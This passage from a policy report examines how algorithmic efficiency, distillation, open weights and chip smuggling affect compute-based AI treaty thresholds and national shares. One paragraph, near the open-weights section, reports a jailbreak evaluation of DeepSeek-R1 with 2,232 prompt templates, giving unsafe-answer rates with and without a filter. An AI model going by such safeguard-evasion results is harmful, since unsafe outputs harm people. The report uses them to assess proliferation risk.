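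This measures the compute needed to run a model. It agrees closely with the 2024 estimate for pre-training, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because a developer can reduce the compute needed to run a model by using more to train it. The rate also varies widely around the average. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell by 31× a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell by only 1.7×.

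Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, averaged four estimates of efficiency progress to study whether AI could speed up its own development. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the price-based figure and the rest to three studies of training, one of them on image recognition, and got 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5×. According to Tadepalli, estimates of efficiency progress vary by an order of magnitude, more than those of any other input.

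Anson Ho's best guess for progress is much higher, at about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The guess counts all training compute, including the later phases, and Ho adds that the number might change from day to day.

| Source | What the rate describes | Data | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training compute for a fixed prediction error | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Nearly 3× | 1.8× to 5× |
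| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Cost of running a model at a fixed score, after removing hardware gains | Prices, April 2024 to November 2025 | About 3× | 1.5× to 7× on GPQA Diamond |
| Scher | Least training compute for a fixed score | Models from 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× (20× expected) | 2× to 200× |
| Anson Ho | All training compute for a fixed capability | Judgement from the literature | 10× | 2× to 50× |
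| Tadepalli | Average of four studies | 2012–2025 | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

The lower and higher estimates mostly measure different things. Those near 3× leave out most of the gains developers made after pre-training, which have been large since 2024. Scher's figures include these gains because the benchmark scores come from finished models. The higher figures also include the effects of benchmark tuning and longer answers, which use little training compute but do not make a model as capable as its score suggests. For the training compute used to produce a finished model, 3× is therefore probably too low and 60× too high, but the data do not narrow the range much further.

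### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher's rate measures catch-up, or how quickly other developers reach a capability with less compute after one developer first reaches it. Frontier progress is instead the improvement that better algorithms bring to the best models. It depends on how much compute old methods would have needed to match today's best models, which nobody has observed because nobody in 2012 trained a model at 2025 scale. Researchers approximate that amount by training small models with old methods at several sizes and extrapolating.

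The compute needed for a given capability may well fall faster for developers catching up than at the frontier. A developer catching up can train on the leading model's outputs, already knows that the capability is possible, and may have read how the leader achieved it. But extra compute may bring sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, which would make better algorithms more valuable there. Scher leaves open which is faster.

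The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a state whose developers are trying to reach capabilities that foreign models have already shown, and for a threshold meant to keep a known capability from spreading. It describes the most efficient developers in the world, so a state moves at that rate only if its own developers are among them. Some Chinese developers are, such as DeepSeek, whose V3.2 model, with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, was on Scher's line in September 2025.

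The catch-up rate determines what a state can do with a fixed amount of compute over time, whatever its rival does. A fast rate does not by itself make the undercount larger, because the leading state's developers can use most of the same methods, and gains that both states share cancel out.

### What the gains consist of

If efficiency improved 10× a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Anson Ho points out that the two models do not look that different. V3 has a mixture-of-experts design and newer components, but each of these perhaps cuts the compute needed only a few-fold. Two explanations for the rest are that some improvements have a larger effect in larger training runs, and that much of the gain came from better data.

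In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the first explanation by retraining old and new designs on the same data. They began with the many small changes developers have made to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, since its introduction in 2017. Most of these reduced the compute needed by less than 2× each. Together with the move to the Transformer itself, they reduced it by 7.9× at small scale, compared with the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

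The paper then compares the Transformer with the design it replaced, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), at a range of sizes. In the first version, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A revised version gives 7.9 and 29. The advantage grows because the Transformer's error falls faster as training compute, C, rises. In the revised fits, the part of the error that training can remove is proportional to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^1.39 (0.093 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 1.39). The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in compute.

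Extended to the scale of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, their results account for a total gain of 3,360× since the LSTM. The switch to the Transformer contributes 352×. A change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text contributes another 3.7×, and it also matters more at larger scale. All the small changes, plus mixture-of-experts, contribute only 2.6×. On this account, the seemingly steady progress came mostly from one or two discoveries whose value rose as training runs grew.

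The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, more than 20,000 times fewer than V3, and the estimate extrapolates the results across more than four orders of magnitude in compute. Varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain anywhere from 485× to almost 36,000×. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more reliable than any particular multiplier.

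The other explanation is that most of what is called "algorithmic progress" comes from better data, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now spend billions of dollars on filtering the pages heavily, choosing the mix with care and adding text written by other models, much of it aimed at the tasks they want the new model to do well. Millidge sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, and cites reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's compressed attention and the Muon optimiser.

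Patel and Han (2026) tested the argument experimentally in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models from scratch using combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the best 2025 data was equivalent to using 12 times the compute, and switching to the newer recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times. Improving both was equivalent to about 15 times the compute over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, well short of the 44 times expected if the two gains multiplied.

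These numbers may not hold for large models. Patel and Han suggest that the choice of training text matters a great deal for a small model because its capacity is limited, while a large model can learn from almost any useful text. If so, data filtering becomes less valuable with scale and the Transformer becomes more valuable. They also argue that much of the work on model design went into making huge training runs possible, which does not show up as reduced compute at 10^19 FLOP. Their experiment leaves out synthetic text and everything after pre-training.

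Neither explanation accounts well for the most recent gains. Scale dependence cannot explain why a model trained on a tenth of the compute matched a larger one from seven months earlier, because the smaller run should have benefited less from scale-dependent methods. Anson Ho makes a similar point about the year to early 2026, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. Later training phases, including reinforcement learning, are probably the other major cause. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about 10× as much pre-training compute. None of the experiments measured that gain, so they probably understate recent progress.

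### Why no single multiplier holds at every scale

If a method's value depends on how much compute a developer has, the efficiency multiplier is a function of compute, A(C), and a training run's effective compute is A(C) × C. A multiplier measured on small models can then be far too low for large ones, as with the Transformer, or too high, as may be true of data filtering.

The choice of reference developer can also change two states' shares of effective compute, even if neither state changes anything. Suppose the two states from the start, one with ten times the compute of the other, both use the same modern Transformer. If the reference developer also uses that Transformer, both states have a multiplier of 1, and the smaller state's share of effective compute is 9.1%. If the reference developer uses an LSTM instead, the larger state's multiplier is 2.4 times the smaller state's because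 of its larger scale. The ratio of effective compute is then about 24 to 1, and the smaller state's share drops to 4%.

Yearly rates also depend on the reference method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that grow larger each year. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but relative to an ordinary Transformer it stays at about 2×, which means no progress. A treaty that relied on efficiency multipliers would therefore have to specify a reference method that developers still use and a scale close to that of the models it covers. With an obsolete reference, a state could appear to be improving its algorithms rapidly when it was only training larger models.

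### How fast a fixed threshold decays

Suppose a treaty sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP because models trained on that much compute have some worrying capability. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of r each year, a developer needs only 10^25 ÷ r^t FLOP after t years.

| Years after the treaty | At 2× a year | At 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
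| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, then after three years a developer can match a model trained at the 10^25 FLOP threshold with 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a twenty-seventh as much. At 10× a year, 10^22 FLOP is enough, a thousandth as much. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3 performed about 6 × 10^22 FLOP a day. At that speed, the original run would take five and a half months. Three years later, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about six days at 3× a year, or about four hours at 10×.

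MIRI's draft agreement is less vulnerable to falling compute requirements than a single threshold would be, because it bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring down to 10^22. Even so, the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would fall below the monitored range in a little over four years at 3× a year, two years at 10× and about a year and a half at 20×. The draft assumes a rate of 3× a year and therefore proposes restricting research on better algorithms. Scher's later estimate implies that the draft's thresholds would become outdated much faster.

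Tillman argues for the opposite correction in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the first version of the scale-dependence paper, which Tillman used, efficiency rose 21,400× from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP it rose only 155×, doubling about every 13 months, or 1.9× a year. A treaty that stopped training runs from growing would also stop the gains that depend on their growth, so a cap would last longer than the 3× rate implies. Most of the 155× came from the move to the Transformer, and the rate would be slower still without it.

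The argument is sound for pre-training, but a cap would do less to slow improvements in data, and developers could still train on the outputs of models that others had built before the cap took effect. Tillman thinks reinforcement learning also improves with scale, but acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive. If Tillman is right, a cap would also slow gains made after pre-training. Only the catch-up figures currently include those gains, and they come from years when the largest runs were still growing.

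The fastest rates give results that are hard to believe when extended over several years. At 60× a year, a capability that initially needs 10^25 FLOP would need only about 5 × 10^19 FLOP after three years, which one Nvidia A100 at full speed could perform in under two days. Scher forecast only one year ahead. A rate of 3× to 10× a year is a more reasonable basis for planning over three years, although the compute needed at the end still differs by a factor of 37 between those two rates.

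## Which efficiency gains help states with little compute

Fast algorithmic progress wears down a fixed threshold, but it does not by itself change how states compare with one another. If the larger of two states has R times the compute of the smaller, and the smaller state's efficiency multiplier is m times the larger state's, then

Smaller state's share of effective compute = m ÷ (m + R)

Only the ratio of the two multipliers matters. The table shows the same threefold gain applied in different ways to the two states introduced at the start, which have 100 and 10 units of compute.

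| Who gains | Larger state's effective compute | Smaller state's effective compute | Smaller state's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Both states, threefold | 300 | 30 | 9% |
| Smaller state only, threefold | 100 | 30 | 23% |
| Smaller state threefold, larger state twofold | 200 | 30 | 13% |
| Larger state only, threefold | 300 | 10 | 3% |

Most of the smaller state's rise to 23% disappears if the larger state picks up even part of the improvement. In the last row, the larger state's developers have good methods that they keep secret, so a count of chips overstates the smaller state's capability instead of understating it.

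### How a shared gain affects leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of an efficiency gain that everyone gets equally. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, and the performance effect is that a given investment yields better performance over time. The access effect can be very large. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

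In the paper's main example, three developers have large, moderate and tiny budgets, and none of them can reach "Capability X" at first. As efficiency improves, the largest developer reaches it, then the middle one, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the largest developer has moved well beyond Capability X. Efficiency gains therefore give followers access to old capabilities, but leaders are still the first to find new ones, including dangerous ones.

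Suppose one state has 100 units of compute, another has 10, and a capability takes 100 units today, so only the larger state can reach it. If both states' algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year and neither adds chips, the smaller state reaches the capability in a little over two years. At 10× a year, it takes one year. In both cases, the larger state has an effective compute of 1,000 by then. The smaller state's share of their combined compute stays at 9%, but faster progress roughly halves the time during which only the larger state has the capability.

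This matters for a treaty because some dangers depend on a state reaching a certain level of capability and others on its being ahead of other states. A state whose model can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if it reaches that level two years after the leader, whatever its share of compute. Pilz and colleagues make a similar point about defence. A better model may find software flaws before a weaker one can exploit them, but even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design.

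They also point out that a shared gain helps the smaller state catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Classifiers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and extra compute has added little since. Once the leader is near the ceiling, further efficiency gains barely improve its performance, and followers close the gap. On such tasks, a tenfold difference in compute overstates the difference in capability even if both states use identical methods.

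Pilz and colleagues first assume that all developers have equal access to better methods. Without this assumption, they expect large investors to have an advantage, because they can hire the best researchers and have become reluctant to publish. For example, OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could gain a large enough efficiency advantage to keep up. The three ways it considered were inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

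### Inventing better methods

Developers short of compute have good reason to look for ways to use less of it. DeepSeek developed its compressed attention and its less compute-intensive reinforcement learning algorithm with far fewer chips than OpenAI or Google had. According to Epoch AI, a developer with small training runs also loses less when one fails, so it can try riskier ideas. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, who credits Chinese developers with making the attention calculation an order of magnitude simpler because they could not just add compute.

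That saving applies mostly to running models on long texts, so it reduces training compute less. It is also a poor example of an unequal gain, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American companies can adopt them.

Inventing new methods also takes compute, since AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. A developer has to test whether an idea still works at larger scale, and some ideas, such as the Transformer, help more in larger training runs. Epoch AI also thinks that the companies with the most compute have the best researchers. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and still earn about twice as much after adjusting for purchasing power.

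Epoch AI also points out that scaling laws, reasoning models and large language models built on the Transformer all came from OpenAI or Google. Both companies had more money and staff too, so this history does not show that compute was the reason for their success. But it is evidence against the idea that scarce compute produces the biggest advances, and Epoch AI concludes that developers with a lot of compute probably find new methods faster.

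Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Chinese companies are probably slightly more efficient out of necessity and have about as much talent. A slight efficiency advantage would raise a 9% share to 10% or 11%.

The leaders could gain a further advantage if AI models become good enough to do much of the research on better algorithms, because the companies that can run the most copies of the best models would then improve their methods fastest. Epoch AI judged in April that this effect was noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. As in the last row of the table, the larger state's multiplier would rise because it has more compute.

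### Copying the leaders' methods

Followers can avoid inventing everything themselves by reading papers, hiring people who have worked at the leading companies, or working backwards from what a new model can do. Knowing that something is possible also helps a developer decide which research to fund.

In Epoch AI's best example, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of Google DeepMind showing that AlphaFold 2 could do it. The team knew only the broad outline of DeepMind's design. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about half as much compute. Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, and several other developers had their own versions within months.

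Fast copying does not make up for a tenfold gap. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. In practice, understanding the method takes most of the effort. MiniMax and Zhipu AI would not need to use so much compute on experiments if they could copy everything. Economists find that the effects of research spreading between companies are real but modest. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%.

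Developers with a lot of compute can copy methods too. Epoch AI has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic, one of the companies with the most compute, reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of its announcement. Published work may even favour the state with more compute at present, because Chinese developers release open-weight models and detailed technical reports, including on how DeepSeek balances the load among its models' experts, while the leading American companies disclose very little about how they train models such as GPT-5.

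Theft is the exception because it transfers knowledge only to the thief. Pilz and colleagues warn that a rival state could steal a model's parameters and gain its full capability without using any training compute.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of a more capable one, the teacher. In the original version, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. For each position in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the student to reduce

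Loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A single position can carry a lot of information this way, because the student learns which other words the teacher considered plausible, and how plausible.

Companies that sell access to a model normally give customers only its text, not these probabilities. An outside developer therefore collects written answers and trains the student to predict them, as it would with any other text. In the formula, this sets p(teacher) to 1 for the token the teacher wrote and to 0 for all others. Lambert considers "synthetic data" a better name for this method, but most people now call both versions distillation.

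DeepSeek tested the text-only version with R1 as the teacher. R1 wrote several answers to each reasoning question, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones and added other material to make about 805,000 examples totaling 4.3 billion tokens. It then trained smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and Meta's Llama series on these examples, without reinforcement learning. The scores below are percentages from *DeepSeek-R1*. MATH-500, like AIME, tests mathematics, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

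| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
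| GPT-4o, for comparison | Undisclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The largest Qwen model distilled from R1 came within 10 points of R1 on every test. DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher. That model scored 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 72.6% and 57.2% for the distilled model. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning on a smaller model takes enormous compute and may still fall short of distillation.

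Distillation itself took very little compute. By the formula for training compute, one pass through 4.3 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/4,000 of the compute used to pre-train V3. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would finish this in about 20 minutes at the speed it ran for V3. This excludes the much larger amount of compute that Alibaba had already used to train the Qwen base model.

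Epoch AI estimated the saving by comparing the students with models that reach the same scores without distillation. The students needed several times less pre-training compute to match scores on GPQA Diamond, and several orders of magnitude less on MATH. This suggests that the saving depends heavily on what the test measures. The 1.5-billion-parameter student, for example, beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but scored far lower on science and programming.

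Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad set of abilities several-fold. Part of its evidence is Olmo 3, an open model trained partly through distillation, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI also considers OpenAI's "mini" models, which are distilled from larger ones and plausibly have several times fewer parameters. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Reductions in tokens and parameters don't convert neatly into compute, and Epoch AI calls the evidence "patchy". It still regards distillation as the most convincing explanation of how developers with few chips could keep up.

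### What limits distillation

The student's size is the most obvious limit. Scores in the table fall as the student gets smaller, and they fall fastest on tests that need the most knowledge or the longest reasoning. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

*Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) tested student models of a fixed size with progressively stronger teacher models during pre-training. Distillation continued to help, but beyond a certain point stronger teachers gave smaller gains than weaker ones. A modified student that reprocesses its input several times performed better overall but still had the same problem. A state that gains access to a much more powerful foreign model may therefore not benefit proportionately unless its own models are large enough to learn from it.

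Gains also shrink as tasks get harder. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the reasoning of three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its score on GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. On the harder MATH problems it reached only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% after training on plain questions and answers.

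Distillation works poorly without the teacher model's reasoning. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 fell from 68.4% to 31.4% after training on another model's answers with the reasoning removed. With the reasoning included, it scored 67.8%, probably no improvement because the teacher was a newer Qwen model with little to add. A company can therefore make distillation much less useful by hiding its model's reasoning, and Lambert thinks this is why Google stopped showing Gemini's.

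Reinforcement learning is harder to replace with distillation. Most of its compute goes to having the model attempt tasks, and a model has to learn from its own attempts, so a developer cannot buy them from someone else. As developers shift more of their training compute to reinforcement learning, distillation can replace a smaller share of training. The leading companies could also keep their best models to themselves, although Lambert doubts that any of them will stop selling access.

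Lambert thinks, though, that a distilled model can sometimes surpass its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of its larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus within the company. A student can also pass a published teacher if its developer works quickly and the teacher's next version is late. Lambert considers it unlikely, but possible, that Chinese companies will pass American models this way.

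### The American advisory of September 2026

How much distillation contributed to Chinese models is disputed. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and it argued in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that rivals can acquire capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. According to Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert estimates that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. DeepSeek had used more than five times as many examples to distil R1 into Qwen as it was accused of collecting from Claude, and Lambert expected the Claude exchanges to have a negligible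 effect on its next model.

The US government went much further on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), joint advisory AA26-251A. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the current name of Zhipu AI), and wrote that distillation from American models was the core of these companies' development strategy and went on "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker charge than saying the government directed the distillation, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence of state control.

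The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because "it does not include the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek got through distillation. They list 12 American models whose outputs they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when most of the listed models did not exist yet.

| Release date | Models on the agencies' list |
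|---|---|
| Before V3 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| Unclear from the name | "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" |
| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July to September 2025 | Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Eight of the 12 listed models came out after R1, so they cannot have contributed to the original V3 or R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek kept updating its V3 line through 2025, and the agencies may have had those later versions in mind. But the $5.6 million figure refers to the V3 of December 2024, and of the models the list names clearly, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to it. The list omits OpenAI's o1, whose reasoning OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting for R1.

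In the revised R1 paper, DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic data from OpenAI. It concedes that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. The statement covers only pre-training, so it leaves open what data DeepSeek used in post-training.

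The agencies do not estimate how much the missing data cost. The tokens were probably cheap. Even at o1's price of $60 per million output tokens, which was high for the market, 4.3 billion tokens would cost about $260,000, less than 5% of DeepSeek's figure. OpenAI spent far more on developing the teacher model. V3 might have cost more if GPT-4 had not existed, but the same is true of any model trained on the recent web.

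China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called them groundless and without legal basis. The ministry's spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. These remarks are more a defense of distillation than a denial that Chinese companies did it. None of the six companies named in the US advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

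The advisory is good evidence that Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale, but weak evidence that distillation explains V3's efficiency. V3's low FLOP count comes from its mixture-of-experts design, which anyone can verify from the published model. Distillation could explain part of V3's quality, and so part of its efficiency multiplier. It probably explains more in later models. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, but Moonshot also used at least three times as much pre-training compute for K3 as for K2, which suggests that distillation could not replace that compute.

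### Whether the gains offset a tenfold gap

Epoch AI concludes that invention, copying and distillation together probably do not make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Invention may favour the leaders, copying helps both sides, and distillation narrows the gap severalfold. Epoch AI does not rule out a breakthrough that would change this, but notes that reasoning models, the one recent advance that was roughly large enough, came from OpenAI.

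If "several times" means three to five, and the other two routes cancel out, a state with a tenth of the leader's compute has 23% to 33% of the two states' combined effective compute, compared with 9% when only chips are counted. If the leader also has secret methods that give it a 1.5-fold advantage, the smaller state's share falls to between 17% and 25%. These numbers are rough because they rest on what Epoch AI calls a weak guess, and they describe the training of near-frontier models. For a narrow ability, such as solving competition mathematics, distillation might close the whole gap.

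The estimate also concerns individual companies, while a treaty would count all of a state's chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, but China's total would also include the chips of Alibaba and ByteDance. Distilling Claude could help a Chinese company with a tenth of Anthropic's compute much more than a larger one.

### Distilled capability rests on another state's compute

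Distillation creates an accounting problem that the other two routes do not. Suppose the smaller state has 10 units of compute and uses the larger state's models as teachers to train a model that would otherwise take 30 units. The smaller state's efficiency multiplier is 3, but its engineers may have no better methods than anyone else. The extra 20 units come from compute that the treaty has already counted in the larger state.

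Part of that compute went into training the teacher and part into generating its outputs. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) measured the energy used at each stage of distillation and found that generating the teacher's outputs takes so much that distillation saves energy only when a developer reuses them for several students. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, reports that the project used millions of GPU-hours to produce synthetic data, a similar order of magnitude to V3's entire training, though on different chips. He calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". When a developer buys the outputs from an American company, the computation happens in that company's data centres, and an inspector in the buyer's country would see none of it.

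A multiplier of this kind can also disappear. If the larger state's companies stop selling access, hide their models' reasoning or quietly degrade the answers they give to suspected distillers, as the three agencies recommend, the smaller state's next model is back to 10 units. Its existing models would be unaffected, but its share for future models could fall from 23% to 9% with no change in its own chips or methods.

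Compute thresholds miss distillation almost entirely. Training the largest Qwen student on R1's outputs for one pass takes less compute than even Miotti's limit of 10^21 FLOP, and three passes would still fall well below the monitored range in MIRI's draft. A rule could add the compute used for the base model and the teacher to the student's total, but an inspector would then have to find out which teacher the developer had used, and the dispute over V3 shows that this is hard to do afterwards.

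### Open weights give capability without compute

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, any state can download the model. A state that has never trained a model can download R1 and gain a capability that took DeepSeek about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to produce, without increasing its own training compute or compute stock. Pilz and colleagues call this proliferation irreversible because the developer cannot take the model back or control how people use it.

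A treaty that counted downloaded models toward states' shares would produce odd results. In the example of two states with effective compute of 100 and 30, if the smaller state releases its best model and ten states without chips are each credited with 30 for downloading it, the total rises from 130 to 430. The larger state's share falls from 77% to 23%, the releasing state's falls from 23% to 7%, and the ten states with no AI industry account for 70% of the total. The releasing state has cut its own duties by spreading the capability, even though no state has become less capable.

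A metric that leaves out open weights has the opposite fault, because it puts at zero some things that states without chips can do. Osmonbekov quotes an estimate by Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, that recent models from Z.AI and Moonshot handle around 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American models. Kanitkar still sees an American advantage on the most complex tasks, but for everyday work the origin of a country's compute hardly matters.

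Running one copy of a downloaded model takes few chips. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up 671 gigabytes, about the memory of nine H100s. A small company can run one copy, but running a million takes a large national stock of chips. Compute is therefore a fair guide to how much a state can use a capability, even when it is useless as a guide to whether the state has it. How much use matters depends on the danger, since a single copy might be enough to help someone make a weapon, while watching a whole population would take a great many.

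Safeguards are often lost when a model is released for download. DeepSeek tested R1's answers to unsafe questions with and without a separate filter that it runs in its own service. With 2,232 prompt templates designed to get around a model's restrictions, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% with it. The download doesn't include the filter, and DeepSeek advises users to add a similar one. The same model can therefore pose more risk in a state that downloads it without adding a filter than in the state whose compute produced it.

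How long open releases will stay near the frontier depends on a few companies. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024, and Meta, which once promoted open models as the way forward, has wavered. Baidu began releasing open models in 2025, citing DeepSeek's success. Each of these decisions changes what dozens of states can do, but measures of a state's compute don't capture them.

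## How closely national compute tracks national capability

If distillation and copying give Chinese developers several times more capability per chip, China's best models should be closer to the best American ones than one would expect from its stock of chips. Checking this requires estimates of the ratio of the two countries' compute and the gap between their best models, and analysts disagree about both.

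### How much compute China has

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the combined computing power of the world's leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about a quarter. China's share has been falling, even though its companies keep buying chips.

The 5% covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei that customers in mainland China bought legally. It leaves out chips from smaller Chinese makers, smuggled chips, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

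Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about as much compute as xAI had at the time. Epoch AI started with chip diversions alleged by prosecutors or journalists, which totalled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported tens of thousands more chips than its Malaysian data centres contain.

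Epoch AI discounted these allegations because courts have not yet tested most of them, then scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators catch about a quarter of smuggling, a rate it took partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and arrived at 530,000. A separate calculation multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China by the volume each one handles, and gave 700,000. The final estimate combines the two. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

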